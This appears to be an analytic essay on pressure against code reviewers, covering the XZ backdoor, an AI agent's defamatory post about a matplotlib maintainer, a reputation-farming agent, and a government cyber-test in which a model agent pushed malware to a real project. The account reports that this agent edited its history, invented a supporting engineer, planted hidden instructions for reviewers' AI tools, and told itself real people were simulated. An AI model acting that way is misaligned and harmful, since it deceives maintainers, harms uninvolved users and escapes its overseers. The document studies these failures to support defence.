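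Golden questions would be more informative. A developer could insert test requests that a careful user should refuse, block their effects, and count how many of them users approve. The tests would have to be as subtle as a real attack, or users could learn to spot them and approve everything else.

Open-source maintainers face a related problem because strangers send them so much AI-written code. An AI agent trying to get a harmful action approved would have an advantage over an outsider sending decoys, because it controls the number, order and wording of the requests its user sees. The user can reduce the number of requests by approving a whole class of actions in advance, but then nobody reviews what the agent does within that class.

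## Open-source maintainers under pressure: XZ Utils and matplotlib

Fact-checkers and security analysts mostly deal with adversaries who never learn their names. Anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to open-source code, but the software often depends on one or two maintainers whose names and email addresses are public. An adversary can therefore target them directly by earning their trust, making them feel guilty for being slow, or attacking their reputations.

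### How code review works

A maintainer decides what goes into a project's official code. Many projects keep that code on GitHub, which Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* describes as a Microsoft-owned hub where developers comment on one another's projects, report bugs and suggest changes. A suggested change is called a pull request. The maintainer reads the altered lines, may run tests and ask questions, and then merges the change into the official code or closes the request. Some older projects take changes by email instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls sorting and reviewing pull requests a "thankless task".

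Maintainers can also give a regular contributor commit access, which lets that person add code without asking. Review then depends on habit or courtesy, and in a project with one or two maintainers there may be nobody left to do it.

Linux distributions assemble thousands of separate programs into an operating system, using the numbered releases that each program's maintainers publish. The people who package these releases also review them, but they can't reread every line, so they rely heavily on the maintainers. One volunteer's approval can therefore affect a great many computers. The charting library matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, according to its volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh, although many of them are probably automated systems fetching the same library repeatedly. XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, comes with many Linux systems because other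 programs need it, and few of the people who depend on it chose to install it.

### Two and a half years on one maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the software without pay. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, largely from public emails and the project's records.

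On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. More followed, and even in retrospect these early changes seem fine. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

That April, an account called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin had not merged one of Tan's changes, although he had already accepted four others. In May, an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

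The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to care. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Within a week, Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens wrote more gently that he was sorry about Collin's health but that people should know their own limits, and suggested that Collin hand one of the two versions to someone else. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

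By the end of 2022, fourteen months after the first email, Tan was merging changes directly. Collin published a release in January 2023, and Tan published the next one in March. The Intercept (2024) explains that, as a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without approval. Nealon (2025) notes in *Beneath the Mask* that Tan's account merged the malicious version in February 2024. It contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in. Collin (2024) writes on the project's website that Tan created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor.

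Nobody had to approve the backdoor as a pull request, so even a reviewer who caught every malicious pull request would not have stopped it. Collin's false approval was accepting Tan as a maintainer, more than a year before there was anything malicious to find. Tan was a good choice on the evidence then available.

Most users would receive Tan's releases only after the distributions' packagers adopted them, and the pressure moved to those packagers. Tan emailed a packager at Fedora, one of the larger distributions. On 25 March 2024, an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian, another large distribution, to adopt the newest release. Other accounts, whose addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, supported the request. Debian updated two days later.

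### Who was behind it, and did the complaints matter?

Jia Tan's identity was still unknown in July 2026, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026). A few weeks after the disclosure, editors at the security news site Decipher said that more than one person might be using the name. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, counts Tan, Kumar and Ens as three identities that pressed Collin to hand over the project. Cox considers the complaining accounts likely fakes because many of their addresses never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't establish that the same person or group ran all the accounts.

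The dates leave some room to doubt Cox's claim that the pressure campaign "worked". Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May. The timeline shows only one complaint from Kumar and a polite question from Ens before then, and the harsher emails all came later. Tan had already been helping for months, in public and in private, and an overworked maintainer has ordinary reasons to promote a useful helper. The complaints may have hurried the decision, or made it harder to reconsider, without causing it. Collin knows more about this than anyone, but in August 2026 his page still described a promised article on the lessons of the attack as unfinished.

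### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the PostgreSQL database, had no role in XZ. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he describes noticing that remote logins on his test systems used far more processing power than they should. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ and posted a public warning on 29 March 2024, noting that he was not a security researcher. By then, most distributions that had adopted the bad releases had included them only in pre-release versions.

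Freund was investigating a half-second delay in logins, not reviewing XZ's code or judging its contributors. Two years of useful work had made Tan seem more trustworthy, but it had no effect on how long a login took. That is an advantage of measuring what software does. The discovery was also lucky, since no organisation can count on a stranger to investigate such a small delay.

### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

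The matplotlib case unfolded much faster than the XZ one, over hours rather than years. It began in February 2026, when a GitHub account presenting itself as an AI agent named MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request meant to make the library slightly faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software released about two weeks earlier that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. Shambaugh closed the request. Like many projects, matplotlib was getting a surge of poor AI-generated code, and its policy required that a person who understood the change be involved in any new contribution.

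The agent responded with an 1,100-word blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and speculated that he was insecure and afraid of being replaced. The post contained some invented details. The agent linked to it in the discussion of the closed request. It later apologised, but kept sending code to other projects.

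Shambaugh tells the story in four blog posts from that month, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He explains that he had reserved the task for beginners and spent longer writing it up than he would have spent doing it himself, because he wanted to teach a newcomer how to contribute. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the particular machine to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code regardless of who wrote it.

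The attack therefore failed to get the code accepted, but Shambaugh calls it effective in another sense because about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. Commenters tended to side with it more where someone had linked directly to the agent's post than where people had read his account or the full discussion on GitHub. His figure is an impression, not a systematic count, and people who comment on a dispute are not a random sample of its readers. The commenters had no power over the code, but they matter because a maintainer who expects public hostility may give in before any appears.

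False claims also spread without further action by the agent. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. It later withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that the same attack "would be effective today against the right person". In his third, he explained why he was a poor target. He had already recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear an obsessive stranger coming to his house. He had also removed his personal information from the companies that sell it, and he had several free hours to write a reply. A volunteer with a secret, a pending job application or a sick child might well decide that rejecting a small speed improvement was not worth the trouble.

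No experiment has tested how many maintainers would give in, so his prediction remains a plausible guess. It is most plausible for changes that look harmless, as Jia Tan's early changes actually were, because the reviewer then seems to give up little by agreeing.

### How much did a person direct the agent?

Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward anonymously, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates to mid-February. Shambaugh reproduces the statement in his fourth post. The operator describes a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to answer without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (One line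 of this denial, read literally, says that the operator *did* tell the agent what to say, probably because a "not" is missing.)

The operator also supplied the file that defined the agent's personality. It was short, in plain English, and used none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. It described the agent as a programming god and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could rewrite the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared.

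Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without being told to | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts, with obvious invented details, faster than a person could, during 59 hours of continuous activity |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send the agent messages throughout, and left it running for six more days |
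| A person wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot for it, and there was no agent | 5% | One study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The activity record is strong evidence against the last explanation. The attack appeared eight hours into the 59-hour record, and the account kept working at regular intervals day and night. The record is much weaker evidence about the other two explanations, because an operator could have ordered the attack with a single short message. Shambaugh has to choose between them partly on the word of an anonymous person who has every reason to play down their part. 404 Media was more sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and warning that people were overhyping and misrepresenting what such agents do.

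Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack, since personalised harassment is now easy either way. He is right as far as the targeted maintainer is concerned, but the distinction matters more for prevention. The threat of legal liability might deter an operator from ordering an attack, but preventing one by an inattentive operator's agent may require software that blocks the agent from publishing anything about a named person without approval.

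### An account that collected approvals

Another AI agent approached maintainers politely that month. An account called Kai Gritun, created on 1 February 2026, opened more than a hundred pull requests across 95 projects and got changes into 22 of them, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* lists Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two well-established tools for programmers, among the projects and reports that the account did not disclose in its pull requests that it was an AI.

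The agent was more open about being an AI when it looked for paid work. It emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited its accepted changes as credentials. Lawson also works for the security company Socket, which investigated and called the behaviour "reputation farming", meaning making many small contributions to look trustworthy.

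*Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (CSO Online, 2026) reports Socket's warning that such agents could create the conditions for future attacks. Socket does not claim that this agent had done any damage. If the accepted changes were sound, none of the maintainers' 22 decisions was a false approval. The risk is that people may later trust the agent because of its list of accepted changes, as a busy maintainer might have trusted Tan because of a similar list.

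Kikar HaShabbat contrasts the agent's few days with the nearly three years of the XZ attack, but the two periods end at different milestones. Kai Gritun had small changes accepted, which took Tan about three months. Tan took fourteen months to get the power to merge code, and none of the reports describes Kai Gritun getting that power on any project.

### Which conditions of oversight failed

Effective oversight needs knowledge, power, self-control and fitting intentions. The XZ attacker undermined the first three. Tan's good work misled Collin about Tan, though Collin still understood the code well. The complaints wore down his self-control, since he had already said he was short of time and energy, and they offered an easy way to relieve the pressure. Once Tan could publish releases, Collin lost the power to stop a bad one beforehand, although he could still have removed Tan if he had known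 about the attack. His intentions were good throughout, but they made him vulnerable to the emails, because a maintainer who didn't care about users would have felt no guilt about keeping them waiting.

Shambaugh kept all four. He knew what he was rejecting and why, and he had the power to reject it. The agent's post put the other two at risk by giving him a personal reason to approve the code anyway. A maintainer who approved it while still thinking it should be rejected would have lost self-control. One who came to care more about a quiet life than about the project would no longer have had fitting intentions. Nobody looking at the merged request could tell whether the maintainer had lost self-control, fitting intentions or neither.

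Sympathy and threats also call for different kinds of help. A second maintainer could have relieved Collin of some of the work, but the attacker was offering the same help. It would have been safe only if it came from someone the project already had reason to trust, or if the project kept requiring another person's approval after promoting a contributor. It might help Shambaugh if decisions came from the whole team, so that an angry contributor had no single person to attack.

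### What AI changes in cost and speed

The XZ attacker spent more than two years doing real programming and writing patient emails to win the trust of one project's maintainer. AI agents can do much of this work cheaply and on many projects at once. Suppose each maintainer has a 1% chance, an invented number, of eventually sharing authority with a helpful stranger. The chance that at least one maintainer agrees is then 20% for an attacker who cultivates 22 projects and 62% for one who cultivates 95. This assumes that maintainers decide independently, and warnings passed between projects would lower the figures.

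A project can require contributors to take part for a year before they get commit access, and AI cannot shorten that year. But with agents doing the work, an attacker could maintain fifty contributor accounts through the wait with little effort. The rule would still have some value, because it gives people more time to notice that the accounts behave alike.

Attacking someone's reputation also takes less effort than it used to. The agent researched and published its post within hours, and Shambaugh spent hours answering it. He points out that one person running a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people.

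Maintainers can use the same tools. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) is a Perl module maintainer's account of using AI to prepare 575 changes and 58 releases. The work closed security holes and fixed memory leaks, but some changes broke things that had worked before, which he says he dealt with within days. He also says he reviewed every change himself. At about 27 changes a day and ten minutes each, that would take more than four and a half hours daily. GitHub writes that agents save OpenClaw's maintainers time but make it harder for them to sign off on a change. It also reports that a good proportion of the first-time contributions they merged came from non-developers who had used an agent to solve a problem of their own. A project that refuses all AI-assisted code would lose these contributions too.

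AI may reduce the work of faking a crowd more than any other part of such an attack. Whoever pressured Collin had to write as several people and keep them distinct for months. An AI agent can open new accounts and use them to argue within a single discussion, as one did during a British government safety test in July 2026.

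## An AI agent that invented supporters for its own malicious code

The British test took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models before they reach the public. AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated computer network. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, one agent went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. When a student warned about the code, the agent argued with him and invented an engineer who took its side.

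### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the exercise as a comparison between two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Neither condition reflects how the public gets these models.

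In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the number of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
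| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two named models. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort, so 17 does not measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The Hacker News calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", and notes that AISI has not established that the two models worked under matching conditions. Chance alone would seldom produce nine out of 43 for one model and one out of 35 for the other if the runs were alike and independent, but the runs affected each other. The outlet reports that an agent running Mythos 5 left access to its GitHub account publicly available, and that agents in three other runs used it, including the one running GPT-5.6 Sol.

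### How a stranger's project became a target

The agent in the most serious case first tried the intended methods and failed. It then searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. One project's name matched a word from the exercise's theme. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email provider also appeared in the test network's records. The agent concluded from these coincidences that a machine inside the exercise would install this developer's software, and that malicious code in the software would then let the agent in.

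The agent was wrong at every step. Neither the developer nor the program, a network scanner called myNetwork, had any connection to AISI. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code could still have reached people who worked on the program or later downloaded it.

### The argument with Sinan Can Demir

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had no role in myNetwork either. After more than 20 internship rejections, he was looking for open-source projects to help with to improve his CV. He noticed that a pull request to myNetwork contained hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page. Reuters was the first to report his account, which it corroborated with archived messages and emails from the time.

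The agent replied from the account that had proposed the change and said the code was harmless. It edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent, which could have made Demir's warning seem unfounded to anyone who arrived later. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that the agent claimed to have left the malicious part in by accident after private testing. Over 34 hours, it used three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after someone caught it.

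The agent then used a second account to join the discussion as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. Brandt claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and urged the maintainer to accept it. The agent used its first account to thank her for her independent verification. It also used invented identities to send five file transfers to the maintainer and another developer. Three were meant to persuade them to accept the code, and two carried harmful files. Elsewhere, the agent left hidden instructions for the AI tools that reviewers use.

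Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He thought a person was writing them, because the writer was lying to him and he did not think an AI could do that to real developers.

His doubt was reasonable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he starts out 90% sure that the code is malicious, and that an honest reviewer would call malicious code clean 20% of the time and clean code clean 95% of the time. If he believes that Brandt is an honest stranger, her verdict should lower his confidence to about 65%, and a second independent verdict like hers would lower it to about 29%. If he knows that the code's author controls her account, her verdict should not change his confidence, because the author would call the code clean either way.

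Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him evaluate it. Running the code gave him evidence that did not depend on anyone's honesty. Claude's opinion was not fully independent of the attack, because Anthropic also makes Mythos 5 and related models can share blind spots. It supported the right conclusion in this case, but neither Reuters nor SC Media explains how much Claude added to what the test had already shown.

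The Hacker News describes someone who ran a suspicious script from the agent in an isolated container. The agent briefly gained control inside that container and searched it for login credentials, apparently without obtaining any. The same person then warned the maintainer about the pull request, so this was almost certainly Demir. SC Media instead places his test after the argument, but both accounts could be right if he tested two different pieces of code.

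### Who caught the code

AISI's August summary credits "a human maintainer" with catching and refusing the malicious code. Reuters instead credits Demir with finding it, and reports that the maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

The two accounts are compatible. AISI's summary also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, but omits that this person had warned the maintainer. According to SC Media, AISI's longer technical report includes Demir under the label "PERSON_C". The summary therefore merges the roles of two people. Demir, who had the knowledge but no power over the project, warned the maintainer, who then acted.

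Nobody has established what the maintainer would have done without the warning, and Reuters could not reach them. They might have read the change closely and found the malware without help, in which case Demir only saved them some time. But they might also have taken the change for a helpful contribution, since it had a favourable review from a user, and accepted it.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives a different order of events, in which the maintainer refuses, the agent creates fake accounts to apply pressure, and the maintainer refuses again. Reuters' version, in which Brandt appears after Demir's warning, is better supported because it draws on the archived messages.

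### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent understood that it was attacking real people. The agent had ruled out a different attack because it might cause harm in the real world. Shortly before it proposed the malicious change, it concluded that GitHub was more likely to be real than simulated. At other times, it reasoned as if what it found were part of the test. AISI had only summaries of this reasoning, which may not have been faithful.

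AISI and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, although the two teams shared and discussed their findings. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, for outside review.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack for AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious change. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks, software replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The team edited this summary to remove misleading wording, such as "personas" for the people involved, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.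 Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the team asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

When asked about an attack after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was working on the task, it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications.

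The replays do not settle what the model knew in July, when the original summary called the maintainers personas and nobody had added clarifications to it. Infobae's headline that the model continued although it knew it was causing harm fits the replays better than the original attack. Missing information is not enough to explain the behaviour, because supplying that information in the replays did not stop it.

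### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of answers, the model cited the most common one, that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, supposedly left as bait by the test's designers. But many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. In about a third of the answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In some, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

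All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than other Anthropic models, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them. As the attack went on, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated. The team had another AI model judge whether the agent's new observations justified this shift. It judged that the observations pointed away from any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and towards a connection in only one.

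Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They have only indirect evidence for that cause because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. A simpler explanation might be that hacking exercises are usually staged, so the model had good reason to expect that this one was too. That could explain its initial assumption, but not why it increasingly called the maintainer simulated as contrary evidence came in, or why it continued attacks that it would have called harmful if asked.

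A reviewer who sees only the agent's messages cannot tell whether it thought it was lying to a real person or playing along with a simulation. Demir would have read the same denial either way. Being able to read the agent's reasoning does not help much if that reasoning makes the attack sound harmless. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's claim that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning had justified it.

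### The timing of a warning

In one set of its own replays, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

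Infobae reports that Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its approach as valid because of its own progress notes, and later signs of harm made little difference. This may explain why AISI's 16 clarifications had no effect on the attack, since they appeared after the agent had already spent a long time on the maintainer's projects. Anthropic's result suggests the same information could have helped if the model had received it earlier.

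Demir's warning came after the attack had begun. It protected the project, because the maintainer could reject the code, but the agent still did not leave the project alone.

### What the faulty instructions explain

AISI made a mistake that may have encouraged the attack. In some runs, it gave agents working on the harder of the two cyber ranges the instructions for the easier one. The agents wrongly concluded that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable methods.

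The mistake cannot fully explain this behavior, because agents in some runs did the same with the correct instructions. AISI had not told any of them to deceive people, but it had not told them to avoid deception or social engineering either. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

A direct prohibition does seem to reduce attacks. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the edited summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack the maintainers, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, compared with all 25 when the summary had only the clarifications. Knowing that the attack would cause harm had not changed what the model did, but an instruction usually did. The exceptions are still worrying, and with only 25 replays, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An ordinary prohibition would appear in the task instructions,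 not in a summary of earlier work, so the model might follow it more reliably or less reliably than it did here.

### Other models in the same situation

Anthropic also replayed the incident with three other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that these models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

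AISI found that in its own replays, five other models often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. These included Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never continued. The wording of the question affected the result. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what a model said and what it did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

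To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, AISI also wrote 100 new scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a stated target and a history of failed attempts, but the model could attack an unrelated party instead. Another AI model simulated the outside world. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its reasoning.

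| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
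| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

This is a fairer comparison of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than the July count, because both faced the same scenarios. Some of the other figures need more care. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it expected practical obstacles, and might deliver one where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 hit its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further in longer ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it took them to be real.

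The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are encouraging but ambiguous. These models more often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

AISI also recorded how often the models tried to influence reviewers. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6%. The reviewers were also simulated, so the experiment shows how readily models try such tactics but not how often a real maintainer would give in.

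### How much credit human review deserves

AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, and the exchange on GitHub supports this. When two accounts contradicted Demir in detail, he began to doubt himself and responded by testing the code. The maintainer rejected a change that a supposed user had reviewed and recommended. AISI also examined all 122 runs, rather than only a failed attack that happened to come to light.

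Still, a single refusal is weak evidence of a high catch rate. If reviewers stopped only one such attack in five, there would be a 20% chance of this result. The three versions of the malicious code don't count as three separate tests, because Demir's public warning had already put the maintainer on guard.

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success "was narrow, resting on human vigilance", and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Demir, for example, began to doubt himself after one false supporter had joined in, and the agent could easily have added more. It had considered returning under a new identity, and according to Infobae it stopped because its run reached the time limit.

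Technical barriers helped, but they also relied on people. GitHub held back automated tests of the newcomer's code until the maintainer approved them, and the maintainer never did. The container limited what the agent could reach, but only because someone had been suspicious enough to use one.

Human oversight of the agent itself went much worse. AISI staff had the power to stop it but did not know what it was doing. The 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*), which would take one person nearly 300 hours to read at five seconds each. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it happened. On 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Demir knew about the malicious code but could not stop the agent and had no way of knowing whom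 to contact.

The evidence therefore better supports the narrow-margin reading. The case shows that reviewers can withstand a coordinated deception, but not that they reliably will. The myNetwork maintainer had a second person's judgement to draw on because Demir happened to be looking for something to put on his CV. Mitchell reports that security specialists responded to the incident by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

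## What a combined human and AI defence can and cannot do

The myNetwork maintainer had help from a student who tested the code in isolation and asked an AI system for a second opinion. Organisations can deliberately set up the same kind of hybrid defence. As with two human reviewers, the second check adds less when both often miss the same thing.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a bad item gets through only if a person and a machine both miss it. The chance of that is

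P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(machine misses, given that the person missed)

The table assumes that each misses 10% of bad items.

| Relation between the checks | Machine's miss rate on items the person missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 10% | 1% |
| Half of what fools the person also fools the machine | 50% | 5% |
| The person copies the machine's verdict | 100% | 10% |

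In the last row, the organisation pays for two checks but gets the protection of one. Correlation that looks mild can also do damage. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes a term for the correlation between human and machine errors. If the human and the machine each have a 10% miss rate, the standard formula for two yes-or-no errors gives a joint miss rate of 1% + 9% × the correlation. A correlation of 0.2, which many researchers would call weak, nearly triples the joint miss rate, from 1% to 2.8%.

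Letting either check reject an item also adds false alarms. If each check independently rejects 5% of good items, together they reject almost 10%.

In many workplaces the machine can't reject anything, because it only advises and the person decides. A correct warning then helps only if the person heeds it, and a false all-clear does harm if it talks them out of a correct suspicion. Let *h* be the chance that the person heeds a correct warning about an item they had missed, and *d* the chance that they drop a correct suspicion when the machine sees no problem. With unrelated misses of 10% each, the share of bad items that gets through is

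1% + 9% × (1 − *h* + *d*)

A reviewer who always heeds correct warnings and never drops a correct suspicion misses 1%. A reviewer who heeds 80% of correct warnings (*h*) and drops 20% of correct suspicions (*d*) misses 4.6%. Whenever *h* and *d* are equal, the reviewer misses 10%, the same as without the machine. Advice therefore raises the catch rate only if *h* is greater than *d*, meaning that the reviewer responds more readily to the machine's warnings than to its reassurance.

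People may respond to correct and wrong AI suggestions in much the same way. In the 2025 experiment *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants accepted correct suggestions about half the time and wrong ones about a third to two-fifths of the time. Reviewers who behaved like that would still miss about 9% of bad items. The participants were not looking for attacks, so this is only a rough guide.

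An adversary can raise both numbers in the first formula. Suppose an attack designed to persuade people gets past 30% of reviewers, and the attacker has also tested it against the detection tool, so that the tool misses 80% of what the reviewers miss. Together, the reviewers and the tool miss 24%, although tests on ordinary errors had predicted 1%. Tests should therefore measure the tool's miss rate, under attack, on the items that reviewers missed.

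Estimating how often the machine misses attacks that reviewers also miss takes a lot of test items. If reviewers miss 10% of 200 planted attacks, only 20 are left for estimating the machine's miss rate. If the machine misses ten of those, its true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Narrowing that range to about ten percentage points either way would take around 1,000 planted attacks.

### What experiments on human and AI teams found

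*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. These differences are in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores.

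The average combines two opposite results, a split that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls decisive. The combination beat both people and AI working alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the losses came in decision tasks, which include most reviewing, while teams creating content gained. It also notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

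Those experiments are now dated, and most did not involve generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and their software adds new studies as they appear. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could support the second comparison, because most experiments did not measure how the AI performed alone. An organisation that tests only whether its reviewers improve with a tool also won't know whether the tool would do better without them.

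Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which gives some support for dividing the checking between them. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Results also varied widely between experiments and covered speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

*AutoAnalysis* itself used both human and AI checks. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, the authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different model family checked a random sample. The authors warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

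These averages measure performance on items the experimenters chose, whereas an attacker looks for items the detector gets wrong. A person who performs worse than the detector on average can still help with those items, provided they have not simply copied its verdict. The averages therefore do not show that a good detector should work alone.

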